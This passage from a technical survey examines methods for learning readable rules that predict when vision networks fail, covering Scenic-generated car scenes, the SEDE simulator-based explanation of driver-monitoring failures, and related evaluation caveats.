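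The set is guaranteed to include the true label for at least 95% of new images on average. This guarantee holds even if the rules are poor, but then many sets will include both labels and the monitor will raise many alarms. It requires the new images and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from a single source.

This guarantee still allows a monitor to miss many failures. If the detector performs badly on 100 of 1,000 images, an error rate of 5% permits 50 mistakes, and all 50 could be bad images that pass as good. Half of the failures would then raise no alarm. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately on bad images, which limits the error rate among those images. They need at least 19 bad images for a rate of 5%, and preferably many more, which can be difficult to collect when failures are rare.

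Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet. Because neighbouring video frames are so alike, 199 frames from one flight contain much less information than 199 separate photographs. And if the calibration set shows meadows but the drone flies over a snowfield, the guarantee no longer applies, just when the operator would most like to rely on it. Narteni tested CONFIDERAI on ten data sets, but had not yet applied it to the rules for the drone's detector.

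## Testing rules on newly generated scenes: car detection in a video game

The drone study used existing photographs to learn and test its rules. If only three held-out photographs satisfy a rule, that is too few to judge it, and collecting more photographs of the same conditions may take months. A simulator can produce hundreds of images of those conditions. Kim, Gopinath and colleagues used one to test rules about a detector's failures. They generated new scenes that satisfied each rule and counted how often the detector failed on them. The conference version of their paper, *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach* (2020), appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

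The study is an early demonstration of the whole process, from generating scenes to testing the finished rules. However, it tested car detection with SqueezeDet, a small network from 2017 designed for self-driving cars. The team trained it on 10,000 images from the same video game that supplied the test scenes. The study's failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current detector misses people.

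### From a program to a labelled image

*Scenic* (Fremont and Yue, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. In the first of the four scenarios, a car stands across a striped traffic island at the entrance to an elevated road. The program fixes the camera car at one point on the game's map and picks a random time between 6:00 and 18:00. It places the other car at a random point on the visible part of the island, turned by up to 90 degrees to either side.

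The program also requires the other car to be entirely within the camera's field of view, in the right half of it, and between 5 and 20 metres away. Scenic rejects any scene that violates one of these requirements. If the program doesn't specify an attribute, Scenic picks it uniformly at random from everything the game offers, which includes 14 kinds of weather, 14 car models and any colour.

Each draw is a list of values, such as "7:40, rain, a red Bison, 12 metres away". Grand Theft Auto V, a video game set in a detailed city, turns the list into an image and supplies the true box around each car, so nobody has to annotate the images by hand.

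In scenario 2, one car partly hides another at a T-junction. In scenario 3, three cars merge into the camera car's lane where the rising sun causes glare. Scenario 4 has four cars. The nearest swerves into the camera car's lane, and an oncoming one drifts over the middle line. For each scenario, Kim and colleagues generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.

An image counted as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8, with hits at an overlap above 0.5. This is stricter for scenes with fewer cars:

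| Cars in the scene | F1 with one missed car | F1 with one false box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (scenario 1) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 (scenario 2) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 (scenario 3) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 4 (scenario 4) | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In scenarios 1 and 2, only a perfect result counts as correct. In scenario 4, a result can count as correct even if the detector misses a car, including the one swerving into the camera car's lane. This probably helps explain why scenario 4 has the lowest failure rate, 10.4% against 28% to 38% in the others.

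### How Anchors finds a rule

Kim and colleagues learned rules with decision trees and with Anchors, a method from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Anchors starts from one case and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep a model's output the same. Suppose a model predicts failure for a scene with a white Bison 8 metres away at noon in the rain. If changing the colour, the hour and the weather rarely changes this prediction, then "a Bison within 9 metres" is an anchor.

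More exactly, let f be the model, x the original case, and z a random variation of x that satisfies the rule A. The rule is an anchor if

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the precision threshold τ to 0.95. A rule that lists every attribute of x always meets this threshold but is useless for any other case, so the algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it. Coverage is the share of all random variations that satisfy the rule.

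There are far too many possible rules to test them all. The algorithm begins with a rule that has no conditions and adds conditions one at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates after each step. It estimates their precision by querying the model on random variations, and uses more queries for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule once the precision is above τ with 95% confidence. Adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage, so the algorithm can also drop any candidate that covers less than the best rule so far. *MAnchors*, a faster version from 2025, reuses rules from earlier cases.

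Rendering a scene for every query was too slow, so the team queried a random forest instead. The 95% guarantee therefore applies only to the forest's predictions. Measuring how often the detector itself fails under the rule requires new images.

Anchors produces a rule for each case it starts from, so the team had to choose among many rules. They picked the one with the highest precision on held-out scenes, breaking ties first by widest coverage and then by fewest attributes.

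### Using the network's internal activity

Kim and colleagues also tried a variant that uses information from inside the detector. Each layer of the network has many units, each of which is either on or off for a given image. They chose a layer whose activity was closely related to whether the detector handled an image correctly, and trained a decision tree to predict this from the layer's units alone. A path through this tree is an activation pattern, such as "unit 12 on and unit 40 off".

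The researchers divided the correct images into those with and without the pattern most closely associated with correct images, then divided the incorrect images the same way using another pattern. The rule learners then had to predict four labels instead of two from the scene's attributes. The finished rules still contain only readable attributes such as distance, because the patterns are used only to sort the training images.

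A detector can succeed on different images for different reasons. Images with the same activation pattern are probably more alike, so a short rule may describe them better than it could describe all correct images together.

This white-box variant produced the most precise success rule in all four scenarios. For failures, it was mostly worse than the black-box version, and in two cases the detector failed slightly less often on the new scenes than on those from the original program (36.5% instead of 38.3%, and 9.9% instead of 10.4%). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weak patterns found for incorrect images, which had support of at most 27.6%, compared with 51% to 82% for correct images. If support means the share of those images that show the pattern, the rule learners had only about 21 failed images with the pattern to learn from in scenario 4.

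### What the new scenes showed

To test a failure rule, the team added its conditions to the Scenic program as requirements, generated 500 new images and ran the detector on them. They evaluated the success rules on the 950 test images instead. The table gives the best rule of each kind.

| Scenario | Correct: all scenes | Correct: under success rule | Incorrect: all scenes | Incorrect: under failure rule |
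|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car on traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3. Merging cars, glare | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| 4. Swerving car | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The success figures are probably a little too high, because the team seems to have used the same test images to choose the rules and to measure them. The failure figures don't have this problem, although each is the best result from four methods. With 500 images, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for a figure like 87.2% and about 4 for one like 44.9%, so even the weak result in scenario 2 is a real increase.

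In scenario 1, the success rule applies when the other car's x coordinate on the game's map is at least −198.1. The failure rule applies when the x coordinate is at most −200.76, the car is no more than 8.84 metres away, and it is the game's Pranger model.

For success rules, the best tree had a higher F1 score, which combines a rule's precision and recall, than the best Anchors rule in every scenario. The detector handles most images correctly, and a tree can find large groups of these images because it divides up the whole table. In scenario 1, the precision and F1 scores imply that the black-box tree's rule covered about 63% of the correct images with a precision of 84%, while the best Anchors rule covered about 37% with a precision of 89%. Each method had the higher precision in two scenarios.

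Anchors produced the best failure rules in scenarios 1, 3 and 4. Failures are rarer than successes and may occur in small pockets that a tree never separates from the successes around them. Anchors starts from a failed image, so it always returns a rule for that image, however unusual. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the conditions sufficient to predict a rare outcome may be so specific that the rule applies to almost no other cases.

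Kim and colleagues report that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero. The rule for scenario 4 shows why. It requires a Patriot as the nearest car, a Baller as the second nearest and a Ninef as the farthest. With 14 equally likely models, this combination occurs once in 2,744 scenes. The rule also restricts the colours of two of the cars, and about 1.5% of those scenes meet that restriction. About one scene in 180,000 therefore satisfies the whole rule, so a test set of 950 images almost certainly contains none.

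The team could test a rule like this only because a simulator let them generate matching scenes directly. With random sampling, they would have needed about 90 million scenes to find 500 that matched. The detector failed on 57.3% of the generated scenes, more than five times the base rate. That is surprisingly high for a rule that probably matched a single training image, the one from which Anchors started, so the forest must have learned something true about the detector. However, 57.3% is far below the 95% threshold that Anchors normally applies to the forest's predictions.

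The test doesn't show which of the six conditions matter. The success rule for the same scenario has only one condition, that the nearest car is one of eight listed models, and the Patriot isn't among them. This suggests that the model of the nearest car has a large effect. One way to check would be to generate another 500 scenes with a Patriot as the nearest car and everything else chosen at random. If the detector failed on about half of those too, engineers could delete the other five conditions and have a rule that covers one scene in 14.

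The success rule also implies a failure rule. If about 57% of scenes have one of the eight listed models in front, and the detector fails on 3.8% of those, then it must fail on roughly 19% of the scenes with one of the other six models. These scenes contain nearly 80% of all failures in the scenario. "The nearest car is not one of these eight models" is therefore a failure rule with low precision but high recall. It is much more informative about where most failures occur than the rule with 57.3% precision.

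Kim and colleagues also report what share of the original feature space the best failure rule covers in each of the four scenarios: 69.2%, 95.6%, 89.8% and 87.1%. These figures don't show that the rules are broad, because they cannot be coverage in the usual sense. In scenario 1, the condition on the car model alone excludes 13 of 14 scenes, so the rule covers at most about 7%. The figures also cannot be the share of scenes outside the rule, which would be at least 93% in that scenario. They might be averages over all attributes of how much of each attribute's range the rule leaves open. A scene with four cars has dozens of attributes and the rule restricts only six, so such an average would be high even though almost no scene satisfies all six conditions.

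### Coordinates, nearby cars and stray pedestrians

Scenic samples the hour, weather, colour and car model independently, so the experiment is better controlled than a study of photographs. If the detector fails more often on one car model than another, the reason can't be that people drive that model more at night. The effect of a car's position is harder to interpret, because moving a car changes several things at once.

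The condition "x coordinate at least −198.1" makes sense only relative to the camera's position. The camera's x coordinate is −209.1, so the other car has to be at least 11 metres away along the map's x axis. Kim and colleagues therefore read the rule as a statement about distance. They had included distance in the table as a separate attribute, but the learned rule used the coordinate instead. If the camera moved to another street, the coordinate rule would fail, while "more than 11 metres away" might still hold.

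Distance may not be the cause either. The camera is fixed and the other car always stands on the same traffic island, so its distance also determines roughly where it appears in the image and what is behind it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) suggests that image position can matter. It used a generative model to paint objects at random positions on the road in real street photographs, and detectors consistently overlooked objects in certain regions of the image. Location appeared to matter more than what the object was. In scenario 1, moving the camera while keeping the distance fixed would separate the effect of distance from that of image position.

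The rules for scenario 1 also imply that the detector does worse on nearby cars, which Kim and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The way images are labeled may partly explain this. When a scene has one car, an image is labeled incorrect even if the detector finds the car but draws a second box on it. The detector could well draw extra boxes on a large, close car seen at an odd angle. The published results don't separate extra boxes from missed cars, so worse results on nearby cars don't necessarily mean that the detector misses them.

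False boxes certainly caused failures in scenario 2. The game adds pedestrians to the street even if the Scenic program contains none, and it offers no way to remove them or record where they are. The detector often mistook pedestrians close to the camera for cars. One such false box lowers the F1 score of an otherwise perfect result to exactly 0.8, so the image counts as a failure that no rule about cars and weather can predict.

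Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why Anchors did worse than the trees in scenario 2, though they didn't test it. The explanation is plausible. If Anchors starts from an image where the detector failed only because of a pedestrian, the resulting rule describes irrelevant details of that image. A tree is less sensitive to a few misleading images because it averages over many. For later work, the team planned to use fully controllable simulators built for autonomous driving, such as CARLA.

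Hidden cars are another possible problem in this scenario. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) explains that earlier versions of the language ignored occlusion when deciding whether an object was visible. A program could therefore require the second car to be visible and still produce scenes in which the first car covers it almost entirely. Missing such a car is hardly a fault in the detector. The failure rule requires the front car to be less than 11.3 metres away, and a closer car usually hides more of what is behind it. The rule may therefore describe how much of the second car was visible, which isn't among the attributes that Kim and colleagues list.

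The other two conditions of that rule are an hour of 7:30 or later and any weather except "neutral". The success rule for scenario 2 contains the same two conditions, so they don't show that the detector has trouble in daylight and bad weather. Both rules came from trees, which apparently split the scenes by hour and weather before splitting them by distance. The rules differ only in their distance conditions and in the car model, which only the success rule includes. A failure rule from a tree is easier to understand next to the success rule that shares most of its path.

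### Newer experiments with generated scenes

Much of the later work uses simulators to search for failures. For example, *ScenicRules* (2026) samples scenario parameters and records which driving rules an automated driver breaks. Generated images are also useful for testing a suspected failure condition, and one recent experiment did this with images of people.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, asked how a person detector depends on light. They first divided the people in a set of real test photographs into ten groups by brightness, and found almost no difference in performance between the groups. A rule learner would have found no reason to mention darkness. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the set were in really dark surroundings, with an average of less than 100 electrons per pixel inside their box. (A camera sensor converts light into electrons,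 so their number measures how much light arrived.)

The team then took photographs of 500 well-lit people and made darker copies of each, adding the sensor noise that a real camera would produce at that light level. The person's size, posture and surroundings stayed the same. As the light level fell from 1,000 to 10 electrons, mean average precision, a standard summary of detection quality, fell from 30% to 10% or less. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. This exact threshold applies only to a camera with fixed sensitivity, and most cameras would raise their sensitivity in the dark.

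This is a stronger test of a single condition than a refined Scenic program, because each dark image is paired with a bright one that is otherwise identical. It also shows that a missing rule can be misleading. The detector seemed robust on the real photographs because they contained too few dark scenes.

Pais and colleagues also checked whether the artificial darkness was realistic. They compared how well the detector found people in real dark photographs and artificially darkened people of similar size and brightness. It performed about equally well on both by most measures, but did better on the artificial images when its boxes had to overlap very closely with the annotators' boxes. That could mean the images still differ in some way, but annotators may also have drawn less accurate boxes in the real dark photographs, where they could see less.

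*SynDORBench* (2026) applies the same principle to fully synthetic scenes by varying distance, light and viewpoint around a single rendered person. If there were several people in the scene, they would also overlap more at greater distances, and the effects of distance and overlap would be hard to separate. The benchmark tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but its design would suit a detector equally well.

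Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, also use the diagnosis to improve the system. They study networks that steer a car in a simulator. Two crashes can look the same in the results even though one network detected an obstacle too late and the other relied on the wrong part of the road. SPHINX therefore collects evidence from inside the network, such as which image regions influenced its decision and how uncertain it was. A vision-language model turns this evidence into a diagnosis, and a language model then designs new scenes that target it. Retraining on these scenes made the networks more robust than retraining on scenes from earlier methods did, which is useful evidence that the diagnoses are at least partly correct.

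A failure in a simulator may still not occur on a real street. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes accepting a failure only if it recurs in three different simulators. This would have filtered out the failures caused by the game's stray pedestrians, but it wouldn't filter out failures caused by flaws that all three simulators share, such as skin or fabric that looks slightly artificial.

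Realistic appearance isn't a sufficient check either. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compares generated driving images with their targets and examines which parts of each image a model relies on. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the generated image ranked high for visual similarity and for preserving the model's output, but the model relied on noticeably different parts of the two images. These models predict steering or identify parts of the road. If the same happens with detectors, a rule learned from generated images could have the right failure rate even though the detector fails for different reasons on real images.

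The most direct check is to look for the same conditions in real data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds the labelled photographs that match a Scenic program. It translates the program into logical constraints and tests whether the positions and directions in a photograph's labels can satisfy them. Among 700 street photographs from Boston, it found every match that three human searchers had agreed on, and several that they had overlooked. Eight of its matches were wrong because the labels were wrong. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to video, so that a query can include behaviour such as changing lanes.

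Engineers can then run the detector on the matching photographs and see whether it still fails. But the search can use only attributes that the real labels include, which for the Boston photographs are each object's position, direction and type. The failure rule for scenario 1 has three conditions, but the labels don't include the car model, and the map coordinate has no counterpart in Boston. That would leave only "no more than 8.84 metres away", and nobody measured how often the detector fails under that condition alone, even in the game.

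## Explaining failures on real photographs through a simulator: driver monitoring

Kim and colleagues could read every attribute of a scene from the program that generated it. Real photographs have no such record, so a rule learner has no table to work with. If a network fails on 240 photographs, engineers usually look through them and try to guess what they have in common. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, a 2022 preprint published in a journal in 2023, describes SEDE, a method that uses a simulator to supply the missing attributes. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg and IEE, a maker of in-car sensors, search for simulated images that a network processes in much the same way as the photographs it failed on. They then learn rules about the simulator settings that produced those images.

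Two of their networks estimate which way a driver's head is facing, choosing among nine poses, and a third locates 27 landmarks around the eyes, brows, nose and mouth. All three receive an image that already shows a face, so they do not detect people and cannot miss them. A failure is a wrong pose or, for landmarks, an average error of 4 pixels or more. The case still matters for person detectors because most street photographs also lack an attribute table.

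| Network | Simulator | Accuracy on simulated images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose 1 | IEE-Faces, 13 settings | 87.1% | 51.7% |
| Head pose 2 | IEE-Humans, 23 settings | 85.2% | 51.0% |
| Landmarks | IEE-Faces, 13 settings | 43.2% | 80.1% |

The team trained each network on simulated faces and then on a mixture of simulated faces and photographs. IEE-Humans produces more realistic images than IEE-Faces, but takes 100 seconds per image instead of 20. The pose photographs come from BIWI, a public collection of 20 people turning their heads in front of a camera. Only two of them sat close enough to resemble a driver filmed from the dashboard, so the team used one for training and the other for testing. All the study's findings about pose failures on photographs therefore come from about 500 pictures of one person.

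### Grouping the failed photographs

SEDE starts with HUDD, an earlier method from the same group. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced it. For each failed photograph, HUDD starts from the network's output and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives a heat map for every layer, which records how relevant each neuron was. The distance between two photographs a and b is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their heat maps:

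distance(a, b) = √(sum of squared differences between matching cells)

HUDD begins with every photograph in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. It chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would make them only slightly tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. The two pose networks each failed on about 240 photographs, which HUDD sorted into 10 groups for one network and 11 for the other. The landmark network failed on about 200, which formed 10 groups.

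HUDD is based on the idea that failures with the same cause should involve the same neurons. With HUDD alone, engineers still have to look at each group of failures and work out the cause. They may notice that every face is turned left but overlook that the light always comes from the same side.

HUDD would need to be changed to explain missed people, because its backward pass starts from an output and a detector may have no output for a person it missed. This problem did not arise in the study, but one possible solution is to start from the background score of the candidate box closest to the person.

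### Three searches for each group

SEDE next looks for simulator settings that produce images like those in a group. It uses genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidates (here 25 lists of settings), combine and randomly alter them, and retain the better ones. Judging a candidate is slow because the simulator must render the face and the network must process it before SEDE can compute the heat map.

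To decide whether a simulated image belongs to a group, SEDE takes the group's most central photograph and measures the distance from there to the farthest photograph in the group. This is the group's radius. The image belongs if

distance to the central photograph / radius ≤ 1

The first search looks for varied images that belong to the group. An image's score is this ratio while it is outside the group, and lower is better. Once inside, its score is its similarity to the nearest other image in the population, which is at most 1. Any image inside the group therefore scores better than any image outside it, so the search first moves into the group and then spreads out.

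For each of these 25 images, the second search looks for a similar image on which the network fails. Among candidates that the network handles correctly, the search gives priority to those with less certain predictions, since a small change may be enough to cause an error. For each failure, the third search looks for the most similar image that the network handles correctly. This image may lie outside the group, because a group built from failures may contain no successes. These comparisons measure similarity between simulator settings, not pixels.

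The searches took a total of 80 hours with IEE-Faces and 400 with IEE-Humans, apparently for each group. At 400 hours per group, the 11 groups of the second pose network would take about 4,400 hours of computing.

Fahmy and colleagues wrote a new algorithm, PaiR, for the first search and compared it with two others. PaiR produced images for 27 of the 31 groups. NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm, produced images for 23, and they were nearly identical to one another. DeepNSGA-II, a variant that archives good candidates and replaces poor ones with random new ones, produced images for 26, and for the pose networks they were about as varied as PaiR's. Choosing PaiR over DeepNSGA-II therefore made little difference to how many failures SEDE could explain.

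### What near-identical successes add

A genetic algorithm passes settings from one generation to the next, so its images can share features by chance. The invented table below shows what could happen if every face in the population had inherited blue eyes.

| Image | Head turned by | Eye colour | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 55° | blue | wrong |
| Failure 2 | 62° | blue | wrong |
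| Random success 1 | 5° | brown | right |
| Random success 2 | 12° | green | right |
| Similar success 1 | 47° | blue | right |
| Similar success 2 | 49° | blue | right |

With only the random successes for comparison, "blue eyes" perfectly separates failures from successes, and a rule learner might choose it. The similar successes have blue eyes too, so including them leaves head angle as the only feature that separates the two groups. They also narrow the possible range for the head-angle threshold from 12–55 degrees to 49–55 degrees.

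This kind of control can hide a cause of failure, just as a medical study that matches each patient with a healthy person of the same age can't show whether age matters. If all the failures in a group show a driver looking up, their closest successes probably do too, and the rule learner will leave out "looking up" even if the network fails only in that position.

SEDE deals with this by adding a range for every setting that the learned rules leave out, from the lowest to the highest value among the failures. That puts "looking up" back into the description, but it would also put back blue eyes. In the files that Fahmy and colleagues published with the study, the learned conditions are in bold and the added ranges are in ordinary type. This difference matters because a bold condition separated failures from similar successes, whereas an added range may only reflect the values that the search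 happened to cover. Engineers can check whether such a range matters by generating images outside it with the other settings unchanged.

### From partial trees to a rule

PART, the rule learner in SEDE, builds only part of a decision tree for each rule. It splits the table into groups and continues with the least mixed group first. When it reaches groups that are not worth splitting, it works back up and checks whether a single end point would predict about as well as the split above them. If so, it replaces the split with that end point. Once it keeps a split after this check, it leaves any remaining branches unexplored.

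PART then picks the end point that covers the most cases and turns the path to it into a rule. It discards the tree, removes the cases under the rule and starts again with the rest, as a covering algorithm would. The result is an ordered list. The study includes an example from a pose network, where "turned" means towards the person's own left:

| Order | Condition | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
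| 1 | turned more than 50.34° | wrong |
| 2 | turned less than 13.34° | right |
| 3 | tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30° | wrong |
| 4 | tilted at most 60° | right |
| 5 | all other cases | wrong |

The 30-degree threshold in the third line has no effect, though it looks important when that line is read alone. After the first two lines, only heads turned between 13 and 50 degrees remain. Line 4 predicts success for those tilted at most 60 degrees, and either line 3 or line 5 predicts failure for the rest. The whole list is therefore equivalent to one rule: the network fails if the head is turned more than about 50 degrees, or if it is turned more than about 13 degrees and tilted more than 60. The first half of the rule is plausible because the left eye is barely visible at 50 degrees.

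SEDE doesn't simplify the list in this way. For each line that predicts a failure, it writes out the negation of all earlier lines, which produces long expressions with redundant conditions. An engineer would do well to simplify these expressions before drawing conclusions from the thresholds.

PART also has very little data to learn from. Each search keeps 25 images, so the table for a group has at most 25 failures and 25 successes, with 13 or 23 settings as columns. With so few rows for that many columns, some settings will separate failures from successes by chance.

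### How often the networks fail under the rules

To check the rules, the team generated 500 new images for each of the 26 groups that had rules, drawing the settings at random from the ranges in the group's description. They compared the results with those on randomly generated images.

| Network | Failure rate on random images | Average failure rate under the rules | Range across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
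| Head pose 1 | 13.0% | 50.0% | 20.2% to 93.8% |
| Head pose 2 | 14.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% to 66.0% |
| Landmarks | 56.8% | 74.0% | 60.8% to 98.0% |

The study's headline figure, an accuracy drop of up to 80%, comes from one group of the first pose network, where accuracy falls from 87.0% to 6.2%. Accuracy in another group of the same network drops by 77 percentage points, but the median drop over all 26 groups is only 28 points. The difference from random images was statistically significant in every group but one.

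The average lift is 3.8 for the first pose network and 3.4 for the second, but only 1.3 for the landmark network. The pose results are useful given so few training images. The landmark rules are much less informative because that network fails on most simulated faces anyway.

Even for the pose networks, half the images in an average region cause no failure. The descriptions are good enough to direct further testing, but an alarm based on them would often be wrong. They also describe failures on simulated faces, although SEDE is meant to explain failures on photographs.

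### What retraining shows about real photographs

Retraining gives some evidence about photographs. For each group, the team generated 50 images from its rules. They combined these with all the training photographs and 5% of the original simulated images, trained the network further on this set, and tested it on photographs. One comparison method added the same number of random simulated images instead. Another used HUDD to select the randomly generated images closest to the centres of the groups.

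| Network | Accuracy before | With random images | With HUDD's selection | With SEDE's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose 1 | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose 2 | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |
| Landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |

SEDE's images raised accuracy by 4.5, 18.65 and about 6.1 percentage points. The largest gain, about 93 more correct answers on 500 photographs, was for the network with the more realistic simulator. When the images came from IEE-Faces, both random images and HUDD's selection made the networks worse, perhaps because the extra training on unrealistic faces hurt more than it helped. SEDE's images also showed unrealistic faces but still improved both networks.

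However, these gains probably overstate how much the networks would improve on new drivers. The team measured the improvement on the same photographs whose failures steered the searches. Those photographs were not in the training data, but the new images targeted their particular failures. For every method, the team also trained the network three times and kept the version that was most accurate on the test photographs, then repeated this process ten times and averaged the results. Testing on a second set of photographs, of people who played no part in the searches, would have avoided both problems.

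The comparison between the methods is more reliable, since each method's result is a best of three. SEDE beat the better of the other two methods by 10.4 points for the first pose network, 9.0 for the second and 6.2 for landmarks. HUDD also used the failed photographs in its selection, so access to them doesn't explain the difference.

The rules may still have helped without identifying the right cause. Images on which a network fails are often more useful for training than images it already handles, whatever the reason for the failure. To isolate the effect of the rules, the team could have added simulated images on which the network fails, chosen at random rather than by group. If those had worked equally well, the gain would be weak evidence for the rules.

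### Does each group have one cause?

SEDE assumes that the model failed on all photographs in a group for the same reason. The original HUDD paper found that simulated images in a group had similar values for some settings, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a common cause.

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test. They took images that six networks had processed correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by darkening or blurring them or by drawing a mask over the mouth. They then checked whether 99 combinations of methods grouped images with the same alteration together. The purity of a group is the share of its images that have its most common alteration.

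Combinations based on heat maps or autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) had a median purity of 65%, compared with 80% for those that used a general-purpose network trained on everyday photographs. At a purity of 65%, a group of 24 photographs would contain about 16 with one cause and 8 with others. The radius would include all 24, so SEDE's searches could collect failures of several kinds and describe them as one kind.

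Attaoui and colleagues think heat maps work poorly for changes that affect the whole image, such as darkness, blur and noise. If two blurred faces have shadows in different places, one on the mouth and the other on the eyes, their heat maps may differ, and the images can end up in different groups even though blur caused both failures. This would be a serious weakness for a person detector, since darkness is one of the causes engineers would most want to find.

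The best combinations describe each image with a general-purpose network, compress the description, and form groups where many images lie close together. The recommended combination had an average purity of 94.3% and found 96.7% of the planted causes. One of the six networks, CenterNet, is an object detector used here to locate cars, and the method found all four of its planted causes. Adapting the general-purpose network to the driving images made the groups much worse, apparently because the network lost the features that distinguish the unfamiliar alterations.

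The recommended combination found a cause 100% of the time when it accounted for at least 18% of the failed images, and 85% of the time when it was rarer. None of the methods did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%.

Heat maps did better when the researchers used failures that the networks already had, such as those at head angles close to the boundary between two poses. Heat maps with the better grouping method had the highest purity, 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended combination, but they found fewer of the causes, 91% against 100%. This test is less conclusive than the one with planted causes, because its causes are the researchers' own assumptions about which settings are difficult. But it suggests that SEDE's groups may be reasonably good for head poses and much worse for lighting.

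Another reason to replace the heat maps is that calculating the distances between them takes a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of neurons and there are hundreds of failures, according to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022). *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) brings these methods together and adds an extended version of HUDD.

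Attaoui and colleagues suggest combining their best grouping method with SEDE, whose code accepts groups from other sources. This may be difficult because the searches also need a way to measure how close a simulated face is to a photograph. A general-purpose network may respond so strongly to the artificial look of simulated faces that none of them comes close to any photograph, and its measurements would then be unable to guide the searches.

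### Causes the simulator cannot show

PaiR found no simulated images that belonged to four of the 31 groups. It found some for a fifth group, but the next search found none on which the network failed. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the cause there was jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw. Because these five groups have no rule, engineers know that they have to look at the photographs themselves.

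The search could also find the wrong cause, which would be more troublesome. Suppose a group consists of photographs in which a hand covers the driver's left eye. Neither simulator has a setting for hands, but turning the head far enough also hides the eye. The network might then rely on similar neurons in both cases, and SEDE would report "head turned more than 50 degrees" for photographs of drivers looking straight ahead. Tests on simulated images would support the rule because the network does fail on turned heads, so finding the mistake would require comparing the rule with the photographs.

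Such a comparison was possible for the pose networks. The BIWI photographs have no full attribute table, but they come with measured head angles, the attributes that matter most for rules about head position. The team could have counted how many photographs in each group satisfy the conditions on head angle, and how often the network fails on other photographs that satisfy them. None of their five experiments does this. The experiments do show that the simulated images are closer to the centres of the groups than random simulated failures are, but the search was designed to minimise this distance, so the result mainly confirms that the search worked.

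Simulated and real failures also seem to differ, judging by the networks' failure rates. The first pose network fails on 13% of random simulated faces and 48% of photographs, while the landmark network fails on 57% of simulated faces and 20% of photographs. Part of the gap may come from different mixtures of head positions. But something rare in photographs must make simulated faces difficult for the landmark network, and a rule learned from simulated failures may describe that rather than the causes of failures on photographs.

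### Later approaches

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses parts of this approach. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) presents ORBIT, a method for simulators that produce images without correct answers. SEDE could not run on such a simulator, because its searches depend on checking whether the network is right. Engineers using ORBIT are expected to group similar images and judge whether each kind of failure is acceptable, so they return to the manual step that SEDE was meant to replace.

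*CAFD* (2026) still assumes that each group of failures has one cause. It counts these groups to estimate how many distinct faults a test has found, and relies on earlier manual checks that images in the same group fail for the same reason.

*SeFaR* (2026) is closer to the idea of near-identical successes. It compares pairs of images, using a vision-language model to describe how they differ in a given feature. It then groups descriptions with similar meanings and reports the most common ones. In one example, one group covered 69% of the pairs. This method can identify differences that no simulator has a setting for, such as jewellery, but a phrase like "head turned further" gives no threshold that engineers could test.

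*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) works directly on photographs, without a simulator. Engineers choose the attributes in advance, large pretrained models fill in their values for each photograph, and an algorithm designed for tabular data searches for combinations of attributes with poor performance. This takes much less computation than hundreds of hours of simulation for each group, and the resulting conditions refer to the photographs themselves. However, engineers have to think of the right attributes beforehand, and any values the pretrained models get wrong will be wrong in the table.

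## Pedestrians in street scenes: which conditions predict a miss

SEDE had to reconstruct the attributes of its photographs with a simulator, but datasets for self-driving cars often include many such attributes already. The test car logs its speed and position, a laser scanner measures how far away things are, and annotators add a class, sometimes a posture, and a rough estimate of how much of each person is hidden. Engineers can test how well these attributes predict whether a detector finds someone. The result also suggests how well rules could do, because a handful of short rules is unlikely to predict misses better than a flexible model fitted to the same attributes.

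### How many misses the attributes predict

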